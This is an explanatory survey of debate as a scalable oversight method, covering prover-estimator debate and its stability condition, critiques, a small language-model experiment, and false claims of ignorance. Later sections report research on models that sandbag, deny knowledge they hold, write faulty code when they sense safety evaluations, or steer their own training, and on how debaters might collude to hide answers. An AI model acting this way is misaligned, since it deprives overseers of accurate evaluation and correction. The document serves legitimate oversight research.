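In the debates described so far, a debater who knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the error has to guess where to attack. Prover-estimator debate lets that debater state a doubt instead. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The burden of proof then shifts to the prover, who must show that these probabilities are wrong. If neither side can find the flaw in an argument, the prover cannot show that the estimator's doubt is mistaken, so the estimator wins.

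Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed the protocol in their 2025 paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In July 2026 they and three new co-authors published a revision that corrects an error in the main theorem.

### The protocol round by round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no".
2. Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
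3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She also divides the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. He can make them depend on each other, for example by saying that exactly one is false.
5. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. If she said "about right", she neither gains nor loses.
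6. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 3 to 6 repeat a fixed number of times.
7. A person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses as in step 5, with the person's verdict in place of the implied probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60% chance and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%, she gains 0.3 on average, and if they imply 40%, she loses 0.2 on average. These amounts are multiplied by the round's weight, which rises by a fixed factor each round so that Bob loses more by being caught late than he can have gained earlier.

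Bob is like a bookmaker who must announce the odds before a customer chooses which side to bet on. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true and he says 100%, Alice says "too high" and gains 0.2 on average. If he says 80%, she gains nothing on average whichever direction she names. Bob therefore has a reason to state his actual doubt, although the payoff in each round is not a proper scoring rule by itself.

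Alice can also express doubt, but only partly. In any round she can say that Bob's figure is about right, which earns her nothing, but she cannot decline to answer in step 1.

### One hidden error among ten subclaims

In their blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to a program with all its logic in one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, but neither its author nor a reviewer can locate them.

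Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 10% chance of being the false one. These figures are consistent because he also says that exactly one subclaim is false. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, his figures would have implied a 35% chance that all ten were true, and Alice could have gained by saying that his 0% was too low.

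Alice now has to pick a subclaim, which Bob has given a 90% chance of being true. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Since she can do no better than pick at random, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high".

Alice can hide the error again by dividing her chosen subclaim into ten more. Bob then gives each of these a 1 in 100 chance of being false. The most Alice can gain by picking a true one is now 0.01, and her average gain is still zero. The heavier weights in later rounds do not help her, because they multiply an average of zero.

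Alice has to attack the overall probability Bob gives a subclaim, 90%, rather than the probability he gives it assuming the others are true. For the last of the ten subclaims, this conditional probability is 0%. If Alice could attack it, she would say "too low" and gain 0.9 on average, even though Bob had described his doubt perfectly.

### How delicate an argument may be

The reversed burden of proof also applies when Alice is honest. If all ten subclaims were true, Bob could still give each a 90% chance and say that one of them was false. Alice, who knows they are all true, would say "too low" and gain 0.1. If the argument had 1,000 subclaims, Bob could give each a 99.9% chance, and she would gain only 0.001. So Bob can deny a true conclusion completely while being almost right about each subclaim.

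The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot much change the probability of the conclusion. If each subclaim's probability changes by at most some small amount, the conclusion's probability can change by at most that amount times a parameter *ρ*.

Suppose people would accept that a drug works if most of 30 trials were sound and favourable, and 20 were. Five of the 20 would have to be flawed before the favourable trials stopped being a majority. If Bob says that each of the 20 has a 5% chance of being flawed, he expects one flawed trial, so he can give at most a 20% chance to there being five or more. The doubt about the conclusion is at most four times the doubt about each trial, so *ρ* is 4. If all 30 trials were favourable, 15 would have to be flawed, and *ρ* would be 2. If an argument needs all *q* of its subclaims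 to be true, *ρ* is *q*.

The protocol uses the same number as the factor by which the weights rise. Suppose Alice divides the claim about the drug only once, and a person judges a single trial. The weights are then 1/16 for the initial reward, 1/4 for the check in step 5 and 1 for the person's verdict. The table shows what an honest Alice gains on average, depending on what Bob says about the drug and about each favourable trial.

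| Bob on the drug | Bob on each favourable trial | Initial reward | Step 5 | Verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |

In the second row, Bob stays consistent by claiming an 80% chance that five of the trials are flawed, and the person's verdict on one trial exposes him. In the third, he tells the truth about the trials, which contradicts what he said about the drug. Either way, he loses more than if he had been honest from the start.

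With the same weights, however, Bob benefits from lying about the argument with 1,000 necessary subclaims. If he says 0% for the conclusion and 99.9% for each subclaim, an honest Alice gets nothing from the initial reward or step 5, and 0.001 from the verdict. She would have received 0.0625 if Bob had been honest. A dishonest Alice whose 1,000 subclaims include one hidden error would average zero, almost the same as the honest Alice. The protocol therefore rejects both arguments, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* says that in doing so it "errs on the side of safety".

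The weights determine when an argument is too delicate. If they rose by a factor of 1,000 instead of 4, Bob would no longer gain from his lie, but the reward for a right answer would shrink to a millionth, which is probably too little to train on. An honest Alice can also look for a less delicate argument. She needs only one, however many delicate ones there are, and training should teach her to use it.

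In the blog post, Brown-Cohen and Irving say that independent evidence can make arguments stable. If each basic claim has enough separate pieces of evidence behind it, the argument can rest on a majority of them, a method of correcting errors that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. The protocol is safe even without stability, but achieving stability this way is safe only if the evidence really is independent, and somebody has to know that it is. Thirty trials that all relied on the same faulty blood test would form a stable argument for a false conclusion, and a person who judged the trials one at a time might never notice.

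### The error in the first version

The original definition of stability covered only small changes in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second trial is sound if the first one is flawed. The corrected definition covers changes in the overall probability of each subclaim. Three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

The difference matters because doubts can be linked. Bob might claim a 5% chance that all the favourable trials share one fatal flaw, and say that otherwise all are sound. This lowers each trial's overall probability of being sound by only five percentage points. But if the first trial is flawed, he gives the second a 0% chance of being sound, which is as far from the truth as possible. The original definition did not cover such linked doubts, so an argument could count as stable and still be open to them.

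The correction also makes the condition harder to meet. When errors are independent, a majority of many trials is more reliable than any single trial, so errors can shrink on their way up the argument. Linked errors aren't guaranteed to shrink, because Bob can always doubt all the evidence at once. So *ρ* is at least 1, and for most arguments it is higher.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the number of times Alice divides a claim before a person judges one.

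Completeness means that an honest prover can win. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, and her argument is *ρ*-stable at every level, her average reward is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), regardless of Bob's strategy or computing power. The theorem still holds if these conditions fail on a small share of questions.

Soundness limits the reward a dishonest prover can earn. For every strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average reward to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more, and the soundness guarantee does not require her arguments to be stable.

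With the weights in the table, an Alice who is always right can earn 0.0625 on average, while one who is right 80% of the time can earn about 0.05. Developers could therefore use her average reward to check whether training has succeeded. A low average would mean either that she is often wrong or that her true answers rest on delicate arguments, but developers couldn't tell which from the average alone. This is the protocol's nearest equivalent to an admission that the debate cannot settle something, though it applies to a whole set of questions rather than to any one of them. A high average is reassuring only if Bob is well trained, since a weak Bob would let false answers through.

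The reward also shrinks as debates get deeper. If *ρ* is 4 and Alice divides claims five times, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096, while a single verdict can be worth up to 1.

The proof of soundness builds Bob step by step. He starts with the same probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth on average, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference, until she no longer can. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished Bob is not too large. But nobody could build him this way in practice, because each adjustment requires the right answers. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

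Whether Bob is "not too large" also depends on the number of subclaims in each division. The bound on his size in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* includes a factor of 2^(2*q*) for *q* subclaims, because he may have to keep track of every combination of true and false subclaims. This factor is about a million for ten subclaims and more than 10¹⁸ for thirty, so the argument about the drug would need to proceed in smaller groups of trials.

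Finally, the guarantee concerns averages over many questions. Suppose the answer to 90 of a hundred questions is "yes", and neither debater can tell the questions apart. Bob does well to say 90% every time. Alice does well to answer "yes" every time, and she expects the same initial reward on the ten she gets wrong as on the others. The payoffs lead her to answer correctly as often as she can, but they do not show which of her answers are correct.

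The order in which the debaters adapt also matters, because the theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best response to it. Alice has to commit first because the proof builds Bob by running Alice against herself. In training, this means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

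### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, who led the earlier debate experiments at OpenAI, praised the technical work in a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it, though the July 2026 revision still has it.

Barnes's main objection is that the protocol does not solve the examples that she and Christiano originally described. She had always seen the problem as one of completeness. Anyone can avoid being fooled by refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated, but this also throws out sound arguments, and the hard part is recognising those. When another reader asked what kind of claim might lack a stable argument, Barnes answered that the definition excludes proofs in which every step must be correct.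 She was discussing the original definition, but a proof with many necessary steps still has a high *ρ* under the corrected one.

Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable if it rarely arose in practice. Obfuscated arguments might be harder to construct than she had thought, or most of what debaters know might be supported by a short, stable argument. She thought it was easy to find exceptions to the second possibility, such as a system that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. But she acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

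Alternatively, a protocol might distinguish arguments that match how the debaters understand a subject from those that do not. Someone who understands the mathematics behind a test for prime numbers can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about it is right, but nobody has a similar intuition about which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Prover-estimator debate has no way to identify arguments that match the debaters' understanding. A protocol that could identify them could rely on them even when they are long and delicate.

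Irving agreed with her comment. He added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation, and he hoped to see more debates between people and more question sets designed to provoke it. Barnes wanted such experiments to aim for right answers with very high reliability. An experiment that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many debates, so each one is cheap and shallow.

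Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked why she was not more impressed. He thought most people who had worried about obfuscation should find the result significant if obfuscation now threatened only completeness. He also wondered whether her concern was that a theorem about the existence of a small Bob has little practical value, but she pressed a different point. Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge, who could not see it, would decide whether it used a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

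Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. In the example with ten subclaims, she could plant an error, wait for Bob to give each subclaim a 90% chance, pick the false one and say "too high". The person would confirm that it was false, and she would gain 0.9 for exposing her own error. Irving replied that the theory assumes the debaters have the same knowledge and methods, and that Bob must in some sense know what Alice knows. In practice, the two could be copies of one model, and Bob could be allowed to see Alice's reasoning. The guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model.

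The verdicts can also be biased. Charlie Steiner, another reader, imagined people who judge any claim improbable if it has a negative tone. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could steer the debate toward one that people will misjudge. If Bob tries to predict the biased verdicts, his probabilities may become inconsistent, and Alice can exploit that instead. Irving answered that such a bias would spoil the result even if people examined every claim in the argument, so a debate protocol can correct only part of the bias.

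### A first attempt with language models

Guan and Hou trained the prover and estimator on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover defended a proposed answer by dividing it into claims about the passage, and the estimator assigned each claim a probability. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, served as judges in place of a human.

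The estimator barely improved during training. With the smallest model, which had 1 billion parameters, its accuracy stayed around 0.6. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, its estimates were near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative with the smallest model and close to zero with the larger ones.

An estimator that says 50% about everything is admitting ignorance every time, and the protocol is supposed to penalize this when the answer is available. A capable prover would pick a claim that the passage plainly supported, say 50% was too low, and gain 0.5. This prover did not learn to do so. Its subclaims were often irrelevant, so it could not show that the estimator's doubt was unjustified.

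Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, not a result of the experiment's small scale. In their view, a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training never reaches. The best evidence is that the estimator did not improve reliably even though they corrected it after every round of debates, using the stronger models' verdicts and a squared-error score. Moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters did not solve the problem either.

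But they also list limits of scale that could explain the same results. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for just 120 rounds took four days. They updated the prover only once every five rounds, so in a run of 100 rounds it received about 20 updates, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. By their own measure, its behaviour hardly changed. That fits poorly with the statement in Guan and Hou's abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The prover changed too little to have converged on a bad strategy or to have had much chance of finding a good one.

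The experiment also departed from the protocol in important ways. The estimator learned from verdicts on individual subclaims, which would not be available where debate is most needed, and did not have to learn from being caught in inconsistencies. To reflect the stability requirement, Guan and Hou had the judge check each final claim several times and took the majority verdict. This makes the verdict less noisy but does not make the prover's argument more stable. The results are good evidence that small models do not easily learn to divide claims sensibly or state useful probabilities about them, but they provide little evidence about whether the payoffs would work for debaters that could do both.

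### Protocols that do without the estimates

The latest theoretical work, a protocol that Li and colleagues proposed in October 2026, keeps the stability condition but drops the probabilities that were so hard for Guan and Hou's estimator to produce. Bob either rejects the whole argument as too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random to pursue. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Subject to that condition, he minimizes the sum of all the weights, and the minimum is *ρ*.

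In the drug example, five flawed trials are enough to overturn the conclusion, so each of the 20 favourable trials gets a weight of 1/5 and the sum is 4. If ten subclaims must all be true, each gets a weight of 1 and the sum is 10. Bob then picks subclaims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he doesn't know which are false.

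This removes two of prover-estimator debate's weaknesses. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob no longer has to know what Alice knows. Planting an error does not help Alice, because she does not choose which subclaim to pursue. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable, because neither debater's best strategy depends on the other's.

One drawback is that the debate has to be repeated many times. If *ρ* is 4 and Alice divides claims five times, it may take about 2,400 debates to be 90% sure of catching her. Barnes's objection also applies, because true arguments that are too delicate still lose under this protocol.

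*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes protocols with no opponent, in which a single prover convinces a checker. The protocols rely on a related condition, that the result must still hold if a small share of the human judgments are wrong. The paper leaves open which realistic tasks meet this condition. The checker must also have a description of the reasoning, even if it is too weak to carry it out, so the method does not cover tasks that people do not know how to do.

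*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a small test of a protocol with one prover and a similar condition. The task was to find the majority result over many partial views of an image of a handwritten digit. The test used 50 images chosen because their majority was clear enough to meet the condition, so it does not show how often ordinary tasks would meet it. For a majority this simple, the checker could also have estimated the answer without the prover, by sampling about as many views as it used in the protocol.

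## False and excessive claims of ignorance

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator who pretends to be unsure loses points when the prover can show that the doubt is unfounded. The 2018 game has no such penalty. A debater gains whenever it wins the argument that a question cannot be settled, so debaters may learn to claim ignorance about everything, or may hide answers they know.

Irving and colleagues note that debate must avoid both too many admissions of ignorance and too few, and that developers can only partly measure whether it does. If Alice pleads ignorance too often, developers will notice because debates stop producing answers. They may not notice when she pleads ignorance too rarely. Suppose she confidently answers a question that the debate cannot settle, and Bob points this out but fails to convince the judge. Alice wins just as she would with a well-supported answer, and Bob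 learns not to raise the objection again.

Even excessive admissions are easy to see only in extreme cases. An admission rate of 60% may be right for a hard set of questions and far too high for an easy one. A debater that hides only a few answers barely changes the rate. If it admits ignorance on 300 of 1,000 questions and ten of those admissions are false, an honest debater would have made 290. Developers could mix in questions whose answers they know, but this works only if the debater treats them like the rest.

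### A second simulation

Irving and colleagues describe a situation in which a debater might win by falsely claiming ignorance. Debate can check a long simulation by repeated halving, just as it can check a count of prime numbers, as long as the simulation involves no chance. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the chance events so that every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

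Suppose the judge has to decide whether to lower a reservoir before a 100-day season in which each day has a 50% chance of rain. Alice presents a simulation with 75 wet days, after which the reservoir overflows. Only about one in 3.5 million simulations would have 75 or more wet days, but Bob cannot point to a wrong step because no single wet day is suspicious. He can still show that the simulation is misleading by counting the wet days, but Irving and colleagues doubt that misleading simulations always have a feature that reveals the problem.

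Bob could instead present a second simulation, also made up of plausible steps, in which the reservoir stays low. The judge would then have two plausible simulations that support different actions, which is evidence that simulations like these cannot settle the question.

Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If her simulation has 51 wet days and the reservoir stays low, he can reply with one that has 75 and ends in a flood. He then argues that the question is open, although he knows that nearly all simulations agree with hers. He can do this without misstating any day's weather. The judge would need to know how common each outcome is to detect the deception, and Irving and colleagues leave open how a debate should establish that. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make every step checkable again, but they think real systems probably could not learn to play that version.

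### Checking whether a debater is pretending

The simplest check on false claims of ignorance is an opponent with the same knowledge. If Bob is a copy of Alice, he can usually give the answer she is hiding and win. The check fails if Bob cannot demonstrate the answer. For example, when all ten switches are on and each debater has only three statements, Alice can say "I do not know" without much risk, because Bob cannot prove the answer they both know.

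Irving and colleagues also suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally. Training should treat these numbers as fixed inputs to the opponent, so that Alice does not learn to adjust her internal processing to manipulate Bob. Irving and colleagues expect this access to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The judge cannot read activations, so it cannot check Bob's report that Alice knows the answer. But if her activations reveal an answer that Bob can demonstrate, he can argue for that answer instead of having to prove that she was lying.

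In Barnes and colleagues' physics debates, an honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg's density varied throughout. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question, to gain time, and asked a new one in return. Cross-examining a saved copy of the opponent makes this kind of evasion riskier. Suppose Bob asks an earlier copy of Alice whether claim C is true, and the copy replies that C is badly framed and neither true nor false. Alice should not be able to rely on C later, because Bob can show the judge that reply. If she gives different answers to the same question, he can show the judge the contradiction.

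Barnes and colleagues thought that the main thing that might defeat this method was a sufficiently evasive debater. They hoped evasion would be a losing strategy, because a debater has to make specific claims to advance an argument. That is a good reason to expect the method to work against a false answer, but a weaker one when the debater claims ignorance. A debater who says that a question cannot be settled may not need C, so losing the right to rely on it does little damage to their case. Bob also will not find a contradiction if every copy says "I don't know".

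The questioner could ask narrower questions that lead up to the answer. If the copy answers them, he can put the answer together himself. If it refuses to answer any of them, the judge still has to decide whether a debater in its position should have known.

Cross-examination may also be hard to train, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the copy on the other side while staying consistent with copies on its own side. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, who can't coordinate secretly but lose unless they choose the same move as their teammates. The researchers think neither this game nor cross-examination has an equilibrium, so the debaters' strategies might never settle.

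All these checks depend on Bob trying to expose Alice. The zero-sum reward gives him a reason to, but both copies might have acquired a tendency to conceal something before debate training began. If both plead ignorance and the judge tosses a coin, each wins half the time. Each would also win half the time on average if both argued as well as they could, so their average reward does not show whether they are holding back. If one of them occasionally gave the answer, it would win, and training would make answering more common. They can therefore keep concealing the answer only if both give it too rarely for training to have an effect.

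### Experts who cannot prove their ignorance

Economists have studied experts who stay silent when nobody can check what they know. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors do not know whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it.

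Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and there is a 75% chance that its manager knows the value. If investors were certain that the manager knew, they would treat silence as a sign of very bad news, so even managers with fairly bad news would do better to reveal it. But because some managers don't know the value, investors value a silent company at about 33, and managers who know that their company is worth less than that stay silent. Half of the silent managers don't know the value, and their companies are worth 50 on average. The other half are hiding values that average about 17.

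Honest admissions of ignorance could similarly make false ones harder to detect in a debate. Dye later showed in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that managers disclose more when investors are more likely to find out whether the company has received information. Access to a debater's activations might likewise lead debaters to disclose more. Unlike in Dye's setting, the opponent can also reveal what a debater hides. If the opponent stays silent too, the judge is in much the same position as the investors.

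### Checking the question instead of the answer

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models experts who want to look competent, such as a scientist advising a regulator on whether a chemical is harmful. Competent experts learn the answer if a question is answerable and can recognise when it isn't, while incompetent experts learn neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. Whoever they advise can later check whether the expert's answer was right, or whether the question was answerable.

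Suppose 60% of experts are competent, 30% of questions are answerable, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Out of 100 experts, 18 know the answer, 42 are competent but face an unanswerable question, and 40 are incompetent. The table shows how likely the client is, on average, to think that an incompetent expert is competent, if the client expects experts to be honest.

| What the client checks | Expert admits ignorance | Expert guesses |
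|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | 51% | 76% |
| Whether the question was answerable | 42% | 30% |

If the client checks the answer, an expert who admits ignorance could be any of the 82 who do not know. Of these, 42 are competent, so the client estimates a 51% chance that the expert is competent. A guess is right half the time, and the client then feels certain that the expert is competent. When the guess is wrong, the client learns only that the expert did not know, and the estimate is again 51%. The average estimate for an expert who guesses is therefore 76%. A competent expert asked an unanswerable question faces the same choice and will also guess.

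If the client instead checks whether the question was answerable, an incompetent expert who admits ignorance has a 70% chance of being vindicated, in which case the client keeps the initial estimate of 60%. If the question was answerable, the admission exposes the expert as incompetent and the estimate falls to zero, so the average is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Guessing works only in the 30% of cases where the question was answerable, because otherwise the expert has claimed to know something unknowable. An incompetent expert therefore does better to admit ignorance. A competent expert with an unanswerable question has an even stronger reason to do so, since admitting ignorance preserves the estimate of 60% and guessing reduces it to zero.

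If 60% of experts are competent, everyone who doesn't know the answer will say so as long as no more than 37.5% of questions are answerable. When half of the questions are answerable, incompetent experts admit ignorance only half the time, and when more than 62.5% are, they always guess. Making questions easier can therefore lead to more bluffing and, over some range, to worse decisions.

The result about checking answers depends on how the client interprets a wrong guess. In this example, a client who took every wrong guess as proof of incompetence would reduce the value of guessing to 50%, and experts would barely prefer to admit ignorance. Backus and Little do not think the client could credibly hold that view, because a competent expert facing an unanswerable question guesses no better than an incompetent one. Checking just whether the question was answerable works only if experts care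 at least slightly about the client's decision. Otherwise, an expert who knew the answer would have no reason to report it correctly.

The rule that Irving and colleagues proposed for debate resembles the check on the question, because the debaters argue over whether the question can be settled. This check can catch a debater who bluffs on an unanswerable question or falsely claims ignorance on an answerable one. Backus and Little suggest asking some experts whether the evidence on a question is solid, but not what they think the answer is. Developers could ask a separate model whether a debate can settle a question, although if that model is a copy of the debaters, it might share their habits.

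But looking incompetent is a penalty only for experts who want to look competent, so it would not deter a debater that was trying to appear less capable than it is.

### Models that hold back on purpose

Researchers have trained models to make false claims of ignorance. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that know a fact, such as the user's gender, and use it in their work but deny knowing it when asked directly. This suggests that a model's behavior on other tasks can reveal knowledge it denies having.

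It is difficult to tell which models are deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately did worse on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. The second team at first classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly suspecting all three harmless ones. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Underperforming models were especially hard to spot if they had learned to imitate a weaker model, because their mistakes then looked like an ordinary lack of ability.

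The investigators also used probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model across many tests, but also raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A debater with access to its opponent's activations might do better than a simple probe, but the result suggests that discovering a lie may not be as trivial as Irving and colleagues hoped.

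Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the underperforming models' full ability. It sometimes also improved the harmless models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Training on other tasks, where the models had not been underperforming, did not restore the ability. This is a serious problem for debate, because developers have no correct demonstrations for questions that nobody can answer, and training on easier questions may not remove the concealment. The exercise involved only a few models, and the researchers had built the underperformance into them directly, so the results may not apply to models that come to hold back in other ways.

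Reinforcement learning may not remove the problem either, because it can only strengthen behaviour that a model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studies models that influence the result of their training by avoiding certain behaviours. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of tests normally and about 20% when those signs were present. Further reinforcement learning rewarded correct code, but the model still did badly when it saw the signs. Versions given less of the faulty-code training recovered much more easily.

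A model can also accidentally get stuck declining to answer, as Che and colleagues' model did with easy questions. Two debaters could likewise get stuck never revealing an answer, whether or not they have anything like an intention to hide it.

Jang and colleagues restored the missing ability by training on correct examples, which took about 100 steps for the coding model. Other models could recognise the underperformance from the outputs alone. Jang and colleagues call these results encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do it through narrow training that is easy to reverse.

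They also tested leading models without training them to underperform on purpose. When these models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about avoiding certain behaviour to influence the outcome. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in their instructions. The main limit was their low tendency to act on such plans, not an inability to make them. So there is good evidence that models can underperform on purpose, but much less evidence that they do so unless someone trains or prompts them to.

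### A safety case that depends on models trying their best

Buhl and colleagues address this problem in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Debate training is supposed to limit how often the agent gives wrong answers, but they say this limit holds only if the model does not deliberately underperform during training. Debaters could underperform by never using a good counterargument, so that people do not learn of it.

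They therefore require "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not giving up substantial rewards by leaving strategies untried. An advantage is that developers only have to find out whether a model could have earned more, without defining scheming or working out why the model is holding back. But the guarantees are useful only if the rewards are reliable. If the judge is easy to fool, a debater that tries more strategies may find better ways to fool it.

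One method they suggest is to stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. But the method requires Bob to try the arguments that might defeat her. If he also habitually leaves them out, her reward will stay high even though she was holding back. The models that resisted reinforcement learning in Jang and colleagues' experiments show how this could happen.

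Buhl and colleagues also suggest taking many attempts by a model that developers already trust, selecting the best, and using it to estimate how well the debater should be able to do. This would help detect a debater that performs worse than the trusted model's best attempts, but not one that conceals abilities beyond them. They also suggest methods that examine a model's internal workings, and expect to need new ones. They acknowledge that they do not yet know how to obtain robust guarantees, which they call a major gap in the safety case. They believe that holding back is the main obstacle to reaching the right equilibrium, but say this is mostly a hunch.

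Their plan for using the agent includes a check that bears more directly on false ignorance. Before anyone uses a research paper the agent has written, a separately trained version of the model debates whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative about the original question. The check has several rounds, and the paper must pass all of them. A paper that falsely reports inconclusive results might contain few statements a critic could prove wrong, but it could still fail for being uninformative. But an honest paper reporting that the question cannot yet be answered might fail for the same reason, unless the checker also accepts a well-argued admission of ignorance as informative.

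## How human and model judges treat admitted doubt

If a judge takes doubt as a sign of incompetence, even a true and well-argued admission of ignorance will earn no credit. Debaters trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to hide their doubts, even if the rules are meant to reward admissions. Psychologists have studied how people react to unsure advisers and witnesses, and researchers have more recently run similar tests on language models that grade answers.

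### Unsure speakers and uncertain facts

Advisers can admit doubt about their own knowledge ("I'm not sure") or confidently describe an event as uncertain ("There is a 60% chance of rain"). Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, compared reactions to these two kinds of doubt in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice and then forecast an uncertain event. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but they did not mark down advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser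 added "probably".

In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had participants choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval (a range likely to contain the true figure), although the difference was not always statistically significant.

A debater with doubts would do better to explain why the debate can't settle the question than to say "I don't know", which may lead the judge to doubt its competence. For example, it could say confidently that three statements each are too few to settle the question. Unfortunately, a debater that falsely claims ignorance can use the same confident wording.

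Confidence influences judges so much partly because they often have little other evidence of credibility. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) includes an experiment, described in the magazine *The Psychologist*, in which participants heard two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and still be wrong.

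MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney also had participants choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other, much as a judge does in a debate. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which witness participants believed. Once participants had evidence of how well each witness's confidence matched the facts, they relied on that. A weak judge may not be able to do the same. In four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Children aged five and six did not, although they did consider confidence and accuracy individually.

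The judge of a debate usually doesn't learn the right answer, but the opponent may show that a debater is wrong about a side issue the judge can check. The experiments with witnesses suggest that this would hurt a confident debater more than a cautious one. If the opponent finds no such mistake, the judge is in the same position as the participants before they heard about the witnesses' error, and is likely to favor the more confident debater.

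In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), users had less confidence in AI answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and accepted them less often. This helps users if the doubtful answers are more often wrong, but if a model expresses doubt at random, they lose good advice along with the bad. The same paper summarises work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were correct, but that the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice.

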